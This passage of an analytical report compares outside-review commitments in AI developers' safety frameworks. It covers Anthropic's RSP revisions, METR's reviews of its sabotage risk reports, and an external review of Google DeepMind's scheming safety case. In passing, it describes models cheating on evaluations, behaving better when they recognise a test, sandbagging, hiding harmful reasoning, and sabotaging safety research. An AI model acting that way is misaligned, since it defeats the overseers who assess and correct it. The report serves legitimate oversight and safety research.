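| Expert input | Anthropic will consult biosecurity experts on threats. Firm, with no minimum | "Will" while developing assessments (firm); "may" before final decisions (discretionary) | "Usually", on draft risk reports. Discretionary |
| Notice to the US government | No clause | If a model needs more than ASL-2 protections. Triggered | No clause |
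| Independent security checks | External reviews and validation. Firm | The same, with plans for further checks at ASL-3. Triggered | No clause |
| External audits of the highest-risk developers | Sketched for ASL-4. Exploratory | No clause | Suggested for the whole industry. Exploratory |

The first three clauses in the version 2.0 column were still there, with the same wording, in version 2.2 of May 2025.

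Anthropic kept the wording of its compliance review commitment almost unchanged, but it changed the procedures a reviewer would check. It must now publish a risk report every three to six months, give the unredacted text to at least 200 employees, and update the board each quarter on reports of possible noncompliance. Anyone can check the report schedule from the publication dates, but checking the other two requirements takes inside access. Passing the review would also be weaker evidence of safety than before. In version 2, Anthropic committed to having specified safeguards in place before it deployed a more dangerous model. In version 3, it presents the most ambitious safeguards as recommendations for the industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

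The change to expert input is mixed. "Usually" is weaker than the old "will", since it allows Anthropic to skip outside feedback on any particular report. But the timing is more useful, because any available comments now go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer before they approve the report. In version 2.0, Anthropic said only that it "may", or in high-stakes cases would "likely", ask for comments that early. The new policy also promises the board less. Under version 2.0, the board and the Trust would see any external feedback before the company went ahead with a deployment. Version 3.4 lists only the decision, the risk report and the internal feedback, which the executives send after approving the report.

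Anthropic's policy no longer requires it to notify the US government of models that need ASL-3 safeguards or higher. Anthropic cited that requirement in November 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) asked whether companies had a written policy of telling outside authorities when a model exceeded their threshold for unacceptable risk. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the requirement three months later. The changelog describes version 3.0 as "a comprehensive rewrite" and does not list the removal.

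There is a reasonable case for dropping the old trigger, because Anthropic already had ASL-3 protections in place by then and telling the government that another model needed them would have conveyed little. But Anthropic could have tied the notice to one of its new thresholds, such as a model being able to replace its whole research staff. It still works with government testers, but without any duty to tell them when a model crosses a threshold.

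Version 3.4 also does not mention the independent checks of ASL-3 security. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections at least as robust as before, though the details may change. Some outside checking continues in practice. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that independent assessors evaluate its cybersecurity and that it makes the resulting compliance documents available on a dedicated site.

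Anthropic also weakened a promise to tell the public about its own lapses. In version 2.0, it said it would periodically release information on internal reports of possible noncompliance. Under version 3.4, it "may" give public notice of a breach if it has substantiated the report and the breach involves a material safety risk. It must still discuss noteworthy departures from the safety practices it has described in its risk reports, a requirement that partly overlaps with the earlier promise.

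### Is there any record of a review?

The policy's wording is weak evidence of whether a review took place. In version 2.2, seven months after first making the promise, Anthropic still wrote that such a review "has not been done before". That remark was gone by version 3.4, perhaps because somebody had done a review, or perhaps because an editor cut an old sentence. The earlier wording is not conclusive either, because version 2.2 changed only one footnote and Anthropic may not have checked the rest.

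Anthropic keeps a public log of developments under the policy. Its entries up to May 2026 cover new versions of the policy, a revised whistleblowing policy and a report on the risk of sabotage by a model, but no outside compliance review. The lack of an entry is weak evidence that no review took place, because the log also omits the introduction of the ASL-3 protections, one of the most important events in the policy's history.

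Anthropic's July 2026 account of how it meets its voluntary commitments is somewhat more informative. It lists nine ways Anthropic may assess risk, including outside evaluations, expert consultations and external certification. The list does not include a third-party review of Anthropic's compliance with the policy, though such a review would have fitted well there. But Anthropic presents the nine as examples, and it could have mentioned a review elsewhere, such as in one of the long system cards it publishes with its models.

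None of the 34 questions in the Future of Life Institute's survey is about outside compliance reviews. The closest one is about how fully a company has implemented its safety framework, and the answer is the company's own assessment.

One article does appear to refer to a review. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to publish such policies, says that Anthropic had informally shared information about the use of its whistleblowing system "in their RSP review with METR". The article gives no title or date for the review. If METR reviewed compliance with the RSP in 2025, that would have been the first review Anthropic owed.

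AIWI was probably referring to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published on 28 October 2025, about a year after Anthropic made its promise. As part of that review, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it. But the review is about whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could cause a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. METR judged whether the evidence was adequate, whether the reasoning was sound and whether it agreed with the conclusions. It did not set out to check whether Anthropic had followed the procedures in its policy. METR also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming some of the assumptions behind the assessment, but it could not publish the answers. Unless AIWI meant a different, unpublished review, the compliance review remains unaccounted for.

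Anthropic made a similar promise about its whistleblowing policy. AIWI quotes the company as committing to verify compliance through "both internal and external reviews", and notes that Anthropic has not explained what the reviewers would measure or how. At the time, staff sent reports of suspected breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if the report was about that officer. An outside reviewer could find out whether employees trust this arrangement enough to use it.

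Security and staff candour may be good reasons to keep a compliance review's findings private, but Anthropic could still announce that a review had taken place. Naming the reviewer and the period covered would be enough to show whether Anthropic had kept this promise.

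## When must Anthropic's risk reports be reviewed by outsiders, and what have reviewers found?

Anthropic must have outsiders review a risk report if the report covers a model that could transform AI research and the public version leaves out important information. It must also do so if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. No report appears to have met both parts of the first condition by early December 2026, and the Trust had not asked for a review of the August 2026 report when that report came out. Anthropic has still invited METR to review two reports on the risk of sabotage by its models and one section of its first regular risk report. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion each time, but in its most recent review it found that the report's evidence did not establish the conclusion.

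### The two conditions

In section 3.6 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic promises that at least one outsider will fully review any risk report that covers "highly capable" models and is "significantly redacted". The section also includes an exploratory statement that the company "will work toward a practice" of comprehensive, public outside review.

In version 3.0, a model counted as highly capable if Anthropic concluded that it could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic gave energy, robotics and weapons development as examples, but for the time being it would test only for AI research. To qualify, a model had to be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. A model that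 excelled at designing pathogens would not count as highly capable if it was poor at AI research.

A report is significantly redacted if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important for judging the overall risk. The omissions must be serious enough that someone with only the public version couldn't meaningfully decide whether they agree with Anthropic.

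Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on a report's risk assessment, so in practice the decision is largely theirs. The condition on redactions is met if either of them, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust finds that it is. Employees who have seen the full text can also object that the public version hides too much. Version 3.0 gave the full text to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) guarantees it to only 200 employees, and the rest of the staff with regular clearance get a minimally redacted version. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

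| Highly capable model? | Significantly redacted? | Must outsiders review the report, without a request from the Trust? | What the public has to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The redacted report and the reviewer's comments |
| Yes | No | No | A nearly complete report |
| No | Yes | No | The redacted report |
| No | No | No | A nearly complete report |

Exempting a report with few redactions from outside review makes some sense, since any expert can read and criticise it without Anthropic's permission. It is harder to justify exempting a heavily redacted report on a less capable model. Such a model could still help someone make a known pathogen, and the public would have to trust Anthropic about whatever was redacted.

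A table of Anthropic's plans elsewhere in the policy lists outside review of risk reports for any model that crosses the research threshold, without mentioning redactions. But according to a footnote, the table only summarises commitments made in other sections, so both conditions still apply.

### Reviews at the Trust's request

Since version 3.2 took effect on 29 April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review of all or part of a risk report. Anthropic must then carry it out, regardless of how capable the model is or how little of the report is redacted. The same version guaranteed the Trust regular briefings and gave it the power to approve reviewers. Previously, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust about them.

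The Trust's members are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the share of directors they choose is meant to grow. The Trust's power to request reviews is therefore the strongest part of section 3.6, because the company's executives don't control whether it requests one. But the Trust's own independence is hard to assess. *Longitudinal review*, an anonymous site critical of Anthropic, points out that the trust agreement is not public and that a supermajority of shareholders may be able to rewrite key rules. A review for the Trust can also be private, so the public might never see its findings.

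### How changes to the research threshold move the trigger

Anthropic defines "highly capable" by its threshold for automated AI research, so each time it edits the threshold, as it has done twice, it also changes when a review is required.

The first edit, in April 2026, clarified the original test, which Anthropic explained could be read as doubling either the overall rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specifies the rate of progress. This is probably harder to double, because researchers who get twice as much done may still have to wait for computing power.

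Under version 3.1, Anthropic could reach the threshold in two ways. Its models might be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defined as within a factor of five. Or AI might progress at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, plausibly because of automated research and in a way that could lead to further acceleration.

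Version 3.4, from July 2026, narrowed the second route. Progress must now also be double the fastest rate Anthropic has seen, without significant help from AI, over at least three generations of models. Further acceleration must seem likely, whereas before it only had to be possible.

Anthropic measures progress by combining growth in computing power with gains in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose, for example, that the fastest sustained pace before AI began to help was a ninefold improvement each year. Doubling that pace would mean an 81-fold improvement each year, because two years of progress (9 × 9) would take one. Now suppose a chip shortage cuts what people could achieve alone to threefold a year, but AI tools keep the actual pace at ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI (3 × 3), which satisfies the comparison in version 3.1. To satisfy version 3.4, it would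 also have to reach 81-fold.

In that example, AI would account for half of the progress, yet Anthropic could redact as much of its report as it liked and would have to get an outside review only if the Trust asked for one. Anthropic explained the edit by saying that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady pace may continue without speeding up. That reasoning suits a threshold about runaway progress but makes less sense for deciding when to require outside review, since a company whose models do so much of its research deserves scrutiny whether or not the pace is rising.

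### From choosing a reviewer to publishing the comments

Reviews that the Trust requests follow the same procedure as compulsory reviews, but may be private. Version 3.4 appears to be the latest version of the rules.

Anthropic first chooses a reviewer, in consultation with the board and with the Trust's approval. The reviewer must have experience with tests for dangerous abilities and know how the results can be misleading, for example when a model behaves well only when its inputs suggest it is being trained. The reviewer should also have reasons to be candid. Anthropic rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on continued work with it and similar companies, though a team that gets most of its income from them could still qualify.

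The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and anyone above them in the organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also must not have relatives, romantic partners or housemates at Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't specify who pays for the review.

Anthropic can redact the risk report it gives reviewers only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, not just because a passage is sensitive. It also expects to spend "some time" answering their questions, but doesn't promise access to the model, the raw test results or the staff. Since version 3.4, it has been able to divide a report among several reviewers, as long as each section is seen by at least one of them. This helps when a report covers both biology and computer science, but it could mean that no outsider reads the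 whole argument.

Anthropic asks reviewers whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, where they disagree and how the company could reduce the risks. They also judge whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any redacted passage matters to their disagreements.

The timetable allows Anthropic's executives to approve a risk report before outsiders review it. Suppose the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report on 1 September and send it to the board and the Trust on 3 September. Anthropic must give it to the reviewer by 10 September and ask for comments by 10 October. By then, people may have been using the model for months, since risk reports cover models already on the market. Anthropic wrote that it would "try to work toward" finishing reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report. It hasn't promised to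 delay a release, or to change anything, if the reviewer disagrees.

If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that it adds little to the risks other developers already create, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves, but even then they don't have to wait for the reviewer.

Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

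### METR's three reviews

All three of METR's reviews were voluntary. Two covered Anthropic's reports on sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as corrupting safety research or planting weaknesses in code. Anthropic wrote both reports before version 3.0 took effect. The third review covered the section on automated research in the February 2026 risk report, the first issued under the new policy.

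| | Pilot sabotage report (2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report (2026) | Automated research section (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | About ten weeks from Anthropic's draft to the dated review | 29 days from start to publication | 63 days from start to publication |
| Non-public material | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, staff interviews | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Survey questions, internal review, some data on the pace of research |
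| View of the conclusion | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed, but only because of evidence from elsewhere |
| Effect of Anthropic's revisions and answers | Issues fell from 23 to 12 | METR dropped eight issues after revisions, two of them significant | METR dropped two issues in anticipation of revisions, one of them significant |

In the pilot, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. Its main disagreement was that the models might be able to do simple harmful reasoning without writing it down, so Anthropic could be overconfident about detecting it. But METR considered this unlikely and thought that models with such limited abilities posed little risk anyway.

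METR also found the redactions reasonable. Anthropic followed METR's recommendation to add a description of some evidence it had withheld about how its models differed in capability. Readers still couldn't see the estimates, but they now knew that METR had seen them. Anthropic (2025) said it made further edits to the report in response to the reviews.

The second review began on 11 February 2026, a day after Anthropic announced the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but raised two major objections to the report's argument.

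The first was that Anthropic's tests for harmful goals might not be sensitive enough. A model that recognises an artificial test may behave better during it. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor. It had used different infrastructure and detection methods for the two models, however. METR was therefore uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from the assessment.

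The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR did not think would reliably catch dangerous new capabilities. METR recommended more rigorous tests, better checks on whether models can tell when they are being evaluated, and wider internal monitoring.

Anthropic revised the report within a week of seeing METR's draft. METR then dropped two significant issues but kept its major objections. One of the dropped issues was about harmful goals that might arise outside reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the other was about which capabilities a model would need for sabotage.

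Anthropic also told METR privately that an experiment on the model's ability to complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated that ability. This information, which was not in the published report, made METR slightly less worried about the ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

In its summary of the review, METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is sensible evidence to use, but it isn't available before a release, so METR might have given a less reassuring verdict if Anthropic had asked for one before launch.

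### Why METR found the automated research section inadequate

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was again the survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

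Five employees initially gave answers that suggested it could. Three thought this likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with only those five, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

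The survey's answer options were a worse problem than the miscount. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest option was "unlikely", defined as anything below a 50% chance. An employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%, so even 16 such answers could not show that the risk was very low. The question also appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have influenced the answers.

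METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had tried to show that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, but progress could become dangerously fast before that point, for example if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the overall direction. Anthropic had also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as weapons research. METR thought this assumption was probably right but that Anthropic should have argued for it.

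METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on the report alone. Anthropic privately provided more evidence, which helped but was still not enough. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a risky field. METR also published an updated review, assuming Anthropic would correct the survey count. In that version, METR removed its complaint about the count and one minor issue, but still judged the evidence inadequate.

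This case weakens the argument for exempting reports that are not significantly redacted. Anthropic didn't ask METR to assess any redactions in this section, yet the section contained an error that an expert would have missed even with the complete text. METR could find it only by asking about evidence outside the report.

It also raises a question about the other condition, that a model be "highly capable", meaning close to automating AI research. The survey was Anthropic's main evidence about how close its model was. If Anthropic relies on similar evidence in future, it could wrongly conclude that no review is required.

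### Vetoes and other reviewers

METR had less freedom to publish its 2026 reviews than section 3.6 gives a compulsory reviewer. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could redact sensitive information and veto publication, though it didn't use the veto. METR reworded one minor point in the Opus 4.6 review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and the later review had no redactions. METR was free to disclose that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if it was never published. In future, METR wants Anthropic to be able to redact its reviews but not veto them.

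The work on automated research began on 6 March, after version 3.0 took effect. Anthropic could therefore have offered METR the terms it had just promised for required reviews, but it kept its veto while the two organisations were piloting the process.

METR did not examine the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, saying it lacked the relevant expertise. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has separately assessed an Anthropic risk report. It apparently had access to the non-public data behind Anthropic's judgement and received answers to its questions.

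### The August 2026 risk report

The August 2026 risk report, which covers the period up to 15 July, was the next test of the rules. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the report describes two unreleased models. One of them, "Model 2", which Anthropic is keeping for internal use, is somewhat more capable than the company's Mythos 5 model. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

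Anthropic reported that Claude had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's clearest tests no longer registered improvements in capability. By Anthropic's account, its models had not crossed the threshold, so it did not need an outside review, however much of its risk report it redacted.

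The Trust could have requested an outside review anyway but had not. It had good reason to ask, because the report covered a model that outsiders couldn't use, and Anthropic had redacted an incident from the public version. METR's earlier agreement had rested partly on how Opus 4.6 behaved in public use, and no such evidence exists for an internal model. Anthropic included a review of the report by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own product and would not meet the company's standard for a disinterested reviewer. Mowshowitz wrote that in the Trust's place he would "at minimum" request an outside review next time.

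### The argument over version 3

The case for version 3 is that the old policy promised more than one company could deliver while its competitors carried on developing AI, and that some of its requirements distorted safety work. Anthropic can now concentrate on explaining its actual risks, and outsiders have much more to examine. Anthropic also argues that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for reviewing risk reports, so it is treating outside review as an experiment. On this view, it makes sense to start with a narrow obligation and do more voluntarily.

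The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, partly accepts this in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The researchers consider it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. They think the risk reports make Anthropic more transparent, but note that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. They also worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They think whether the new policy does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

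Mowshowitz was initially sceptical of the risk reports but now thinks he was wrong, because Anthropic has disclosed alarming information that it could have withheld. He finds the new wording on automated research harder to parse but acceptable. His main objection is to the thresholds, because he expects that if a model technically crossed one but seemed harmless, Anthropic or a rival would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. If he is right about how companies behave, a compulsory review is least likely when Anthropic is sure it doesn't need one, which is when an outsider's doubts would be most useful.

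He also points out that Anthropic noticed some serious incidents in its own testing only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records. An outside review of a risk report might not have caught these either, since a reviewer mostly tests the argument the company presents. Finding problems the company has missed takes an independent investigation, closer to the one METR attempted across four developers in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

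The claim that outside review is still an experiment is weaker now than it was in February 2026, because METR has since completed two more reviews, both of which found faults that Anthropic then corrected or was expected to correct. Anthropic could require outside review of every risk report, or at least every heavily redacted one, without inventing a new procedure. The practical difficulty is the workload, since METR needed nine weeks to review a single section and Anthropic has promised a full report every three to six months.

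## What have Google DeepMind and other developers promised?

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has never firmly promised that outsiders will check its safety work. In 2024 it said it would explore how to involve independent third parties. Since September 2025 it has said it will involve outsiders where "required or appropriate", which mostly leaves the choice to Google. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, went much further in February 2025 by promising an external audit every year. No completed audit appears to have become public by early December 2026.

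### Four versions of Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. The framework called its capability thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", and the company planned to test its models often enough to get a warning before one reached a threshold. In a list of future work, Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that it would "explore how to appropriately involve independent third parties" in assessing and reducing risks.

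The introduction to version 1.0 listed four core components of the general approach behind the framework. The last, involving external parties "where appropriate", was discretionary. The company's announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), described only three components: identifying dangerous capabilities, testing for them and applying safeguards.

In version 2.0, from February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) dropped the plan to explore a role for third parties from its list of future work, less than nine months after making it. Neither later version restores the plan. In version 2.0, the company wrote instead that it "may use additional external evaluators" if it needed their expertise to judge how close a model was to a threshold. This was more concrete than the 2024 statement because it gave outsiders a specific task, but Google DeepMind would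 decide whether it needed them.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) dropped that sentence too. In it, the company said it would review "external evaluations" as appropriate and "may engage relevant and appropriate external actors, including governments" where appropriate. The introduction now read "Where required or appropriate, involve external parties". "Required" presumably refers to legal duties, which would bind Google whatever it wrote in its framework.

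Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, dated 17 April. It keeps these passages almost unchanged, apart from deleting one "appropriate". The company's web page *Frontier safety* still listed version 3.1 as the latest in late July, and no successor seems to have come out by early December.

Google DeepMind never made a firm promise of outside review, unlike OpenAI, which once committed to audits. It did drop its stated intention to work out a proper role for outsiders, and later the only sentence that said what outside evaluators might do. The company still says it will involve "internal and external experts as needed" when a model nears a threshold, but it could decide that it needs only internal experts.

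### Who checks Google DeepMind's decisions?

Google DeepMind reviews version 3.1 of its safety framework at least once a year. The review covers whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it, so it is broader than Anthropic's promised compliance review. But Google DeepMind carries out the review itself, and "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" then look at the result.

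The company has also become vaguer about who those bodies are. In version 2.0 it named three internal councils that might approve its response to a warning, and said that one of them, the AGI Safety Council, would periodically review how staff carried out the framework. Version 3.1 adds a one-paragraph section on governance that names no council or officer. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute urged Google DeepMind to establish clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considered the update an improvement overall, but called the governance section "thin" and found that the framework still relied on internal judgement "with limited external accountability".

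Governments may not learn much either. If a model reaches a Critical Capability Level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google DeepMind "aims" to share relevant information with the authorities. The company itself judges whether its safeguards have mitigated the risk. If it decides they have, it doesn't have to tell anyone that the model reached that level.

In Google DeepMind's defence, it describes its framework as based on "early and evolving research", so a detailed promise about outside review could soon look outdated. It has also published material that lets outsiders criticise its reasoning without being invited to, such as its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The release of that model also led to a dispute over government testers' access.

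### The safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. It consists of a main claim, smaller claims that together imply it, and test results, research or reasoning to support each smaller claim. This structure makes the argument easier to check, because a reviewer can point to the exact step that fails.

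In 2025 Google DeepMind published a case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and situational awareness, the ability to discover and use facts about its own deployment.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

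If both premises are true, the model can't cause severe harm in this way, even if it tries. Google DeepMind therefore did not have to prove that the model wouldn't try, which is harder. It supported the first premise with published research and its own threat analysis, and the second with tests that served as proxies for the real abilities.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this argument done with little help from the company. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or roughly four months of one person's work in total. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and was able to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the team worked from public documents, whereas METR had seen unredacted reports and questioned staff when it reviewed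 Anthropic's work.

The reviewers first read the case separately so that they wouldn't adopt each other's opinions. Two of them then looked for reasons to doubt each step of the argument. Each took one branch and criticised the other's findings. The team also worked out its own routes by which the model could cause harm and wrote three counter-arguments. It tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that the model is safe.

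### What the reviewers found

The reviewers' most serious objection was to the first premise. They gave two examples of great damage done without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

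The Knight Capital example is the weaker of the two because Barrett and colleagues set the financial threshold for severe harm at $1 billion. Both incidents were accidents, so they don't establish how much stealth a deliberate saboteur would need. But they show that one bad change can get past ordinary checks and do enormous damage. A misaligned model with the right access might need only one such change, and it could look like an honest mistake.

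Google DeepMind had also claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, citing "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no worked examples, only a short paragraph arguing that oversight of employees has usually been enough to stop sabotage. They thought the comparison was weak because an AI system can work faster than people and produce more than they can realistically check, and many copies of it can make the same error at once.

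On the second premise, the reviewers thought the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model did badly on these particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use. Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. This is a problem for a test of stealth, because a model with enough stealth might be able to sandbag without being detected.

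The scope was also unclear. Google DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the case, or say whether the claim covered the model alone or also the tools and memory people might give it. It applied the case to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. The case also had no expiry condition. The reviewers considered this a fundamental problem because the company is trying to improve some of the abilities the model must lack for the argument to work.

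The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a decision to deploy a model, but could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to make such a decision or had written it as a research exercise. The gaps would matter much less if it was only an exercise. The reviewers also praised the case as unusually explicit and said its shortcomings reflected the state of the field.

The outside reviewers found a weak premise using only published material. But they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind lacked a full analysis of the hazards or had kept one private, so they spent part of their time making their own. With closer contact, they could have requested the missing documents at the start. They recommend that developers who withhold evidence at least disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

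In version 3.1 of its safety framework, Google DeepMind made stealth and situational awareness a "Tracked Capability Level", a new tier for less severe risks. Models that reach this level get periodic risk assessments, but Google DeepMind requires a safety case only at the higher Critical Capability Levels. An internal body judges the safety case, and no outsider has to read it.

### How the scoring study worked

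*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the wording of twelve companies' frameworks. Most of the team works at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management. They scored each company on 65 criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores range from 0%, for not mentioning the subject, to 100%, for text that meets the highest standard. Discretionary wording scores lower than a firm commitment. Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

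Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. On external audit, G42 scored 90%, Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50% and Cohere 25%. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each scored 10%.

These scores measure what companies' frameworks say, not what the companies do. A company that promises an audit could score well even if it then chose an auditor with too little expertise or independence, or never commissioned an audit at all. Another could let outsiders examine its models thoroughly and still score badly because its framework doesn't mention them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results.

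The external-audit score also combines different kinds of checks. Cohere earned its 25% partly for outside penetration testing, in which hired specialists try to break into a company's systems. That can reveal whether a thief could steal a model, but not whether the model can help someone make a weapon. The scores therefore don't show that outsiders examine Cohere's models more closely than Google DeepMind's.

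All twelve companies scored 0% on a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, which is more damning than the ranking. So even a company that committed to outside testing had not promised in its framework to let the testers report freely.

The study also predates the 2026 revisions. For instance, it covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, though Anthropic has kept the compliance review that accounted for most of its score. Google DeepMind's score of 10% probably wouldn't change much either, since version 3.1 of its framework adds no outside audit.

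### The other developers compared

The table compares Google DeepMind's current framework with those of seven other developers that METR listed in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute counted Meta and xAI among the companies that had published or updated frameworks by July 2026, so their current promises may differ from the wording in the table. "Not established" means there is no clear evidence either way.

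| Company and version | Wording on outside checks | Grade | External-audit score | Evidence of performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | "May engage relevant external actors" where appropriate | Discretionary | 10%, before version 3.1 | Outsiders reviewed one published safety case, which the framework did not require |
| G42, February 2025 | "Annual external audits" of compliance | Firm | 90% | No completed audit made public |
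| Cohere, 2025 text | "Independent third-party penetration testing", and red-teaming with outsiders | Unclear, and covers testing only | 25% | Not established |
| Microsoft, 2025 text | Mentions the value of learning from outside review | No concrete audit promise | 10% | Not established |
| Meta, 2025 text, since updated | Involves outside experts "where relevant" | Discretionary | 10% | Not established |
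| xAI, August 2025 text, since updated | Might involve outside experts, and specifies levels of access for them | Discretionary | 10% | Not established |
| Amazon, 2025 text | No audit clause identified | None identified | Not discussed | Not established |
| NVIDIA, 2025 text | No audit clause identified | None identified | Not discussed | Not established |

The last two rows are the least certain. Stelling and colleagues do not mention Amazon or NVIDIA when discussing external audit, which suggests that neither had a notable clause on it, but either company may mention outsiders elsewhere. The study describes only internal procedures at the two companies. At Amazon, for example, a team that finds that a model has crossed a threshold reports to the senior vice-president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. NVIDIA interviews its own engineers about possible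 risks.

Companies also use "independent" to describe internal checks. Microsoft's framework is subject to "independent internal audit", which can be useful if the auditors don't report to the people who build the models. G42 describes its Responsible AI Review Committee, which can halt a project in extreme cases, as "an independent evaluation body" for the group's companies.

xAI's clause has one unusual strength, in that it specifies how much access outside reviewers would get. Most companies leave this to a private contract. But xAI didn't commit itself to inviting any reviewers, so the access levels matter only if it chooses to.

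### Has anyone audited G42?

G42 published its framework in February 2025, after working on it with SaferAI and METR. In its launch statement, G42 said it would "engage in annual external reviews to ensure compliance" and publish a transparency report. In the framework, it called these checks "annual external audits to verify compliance with the Framework", according to Stelling and colleagues.

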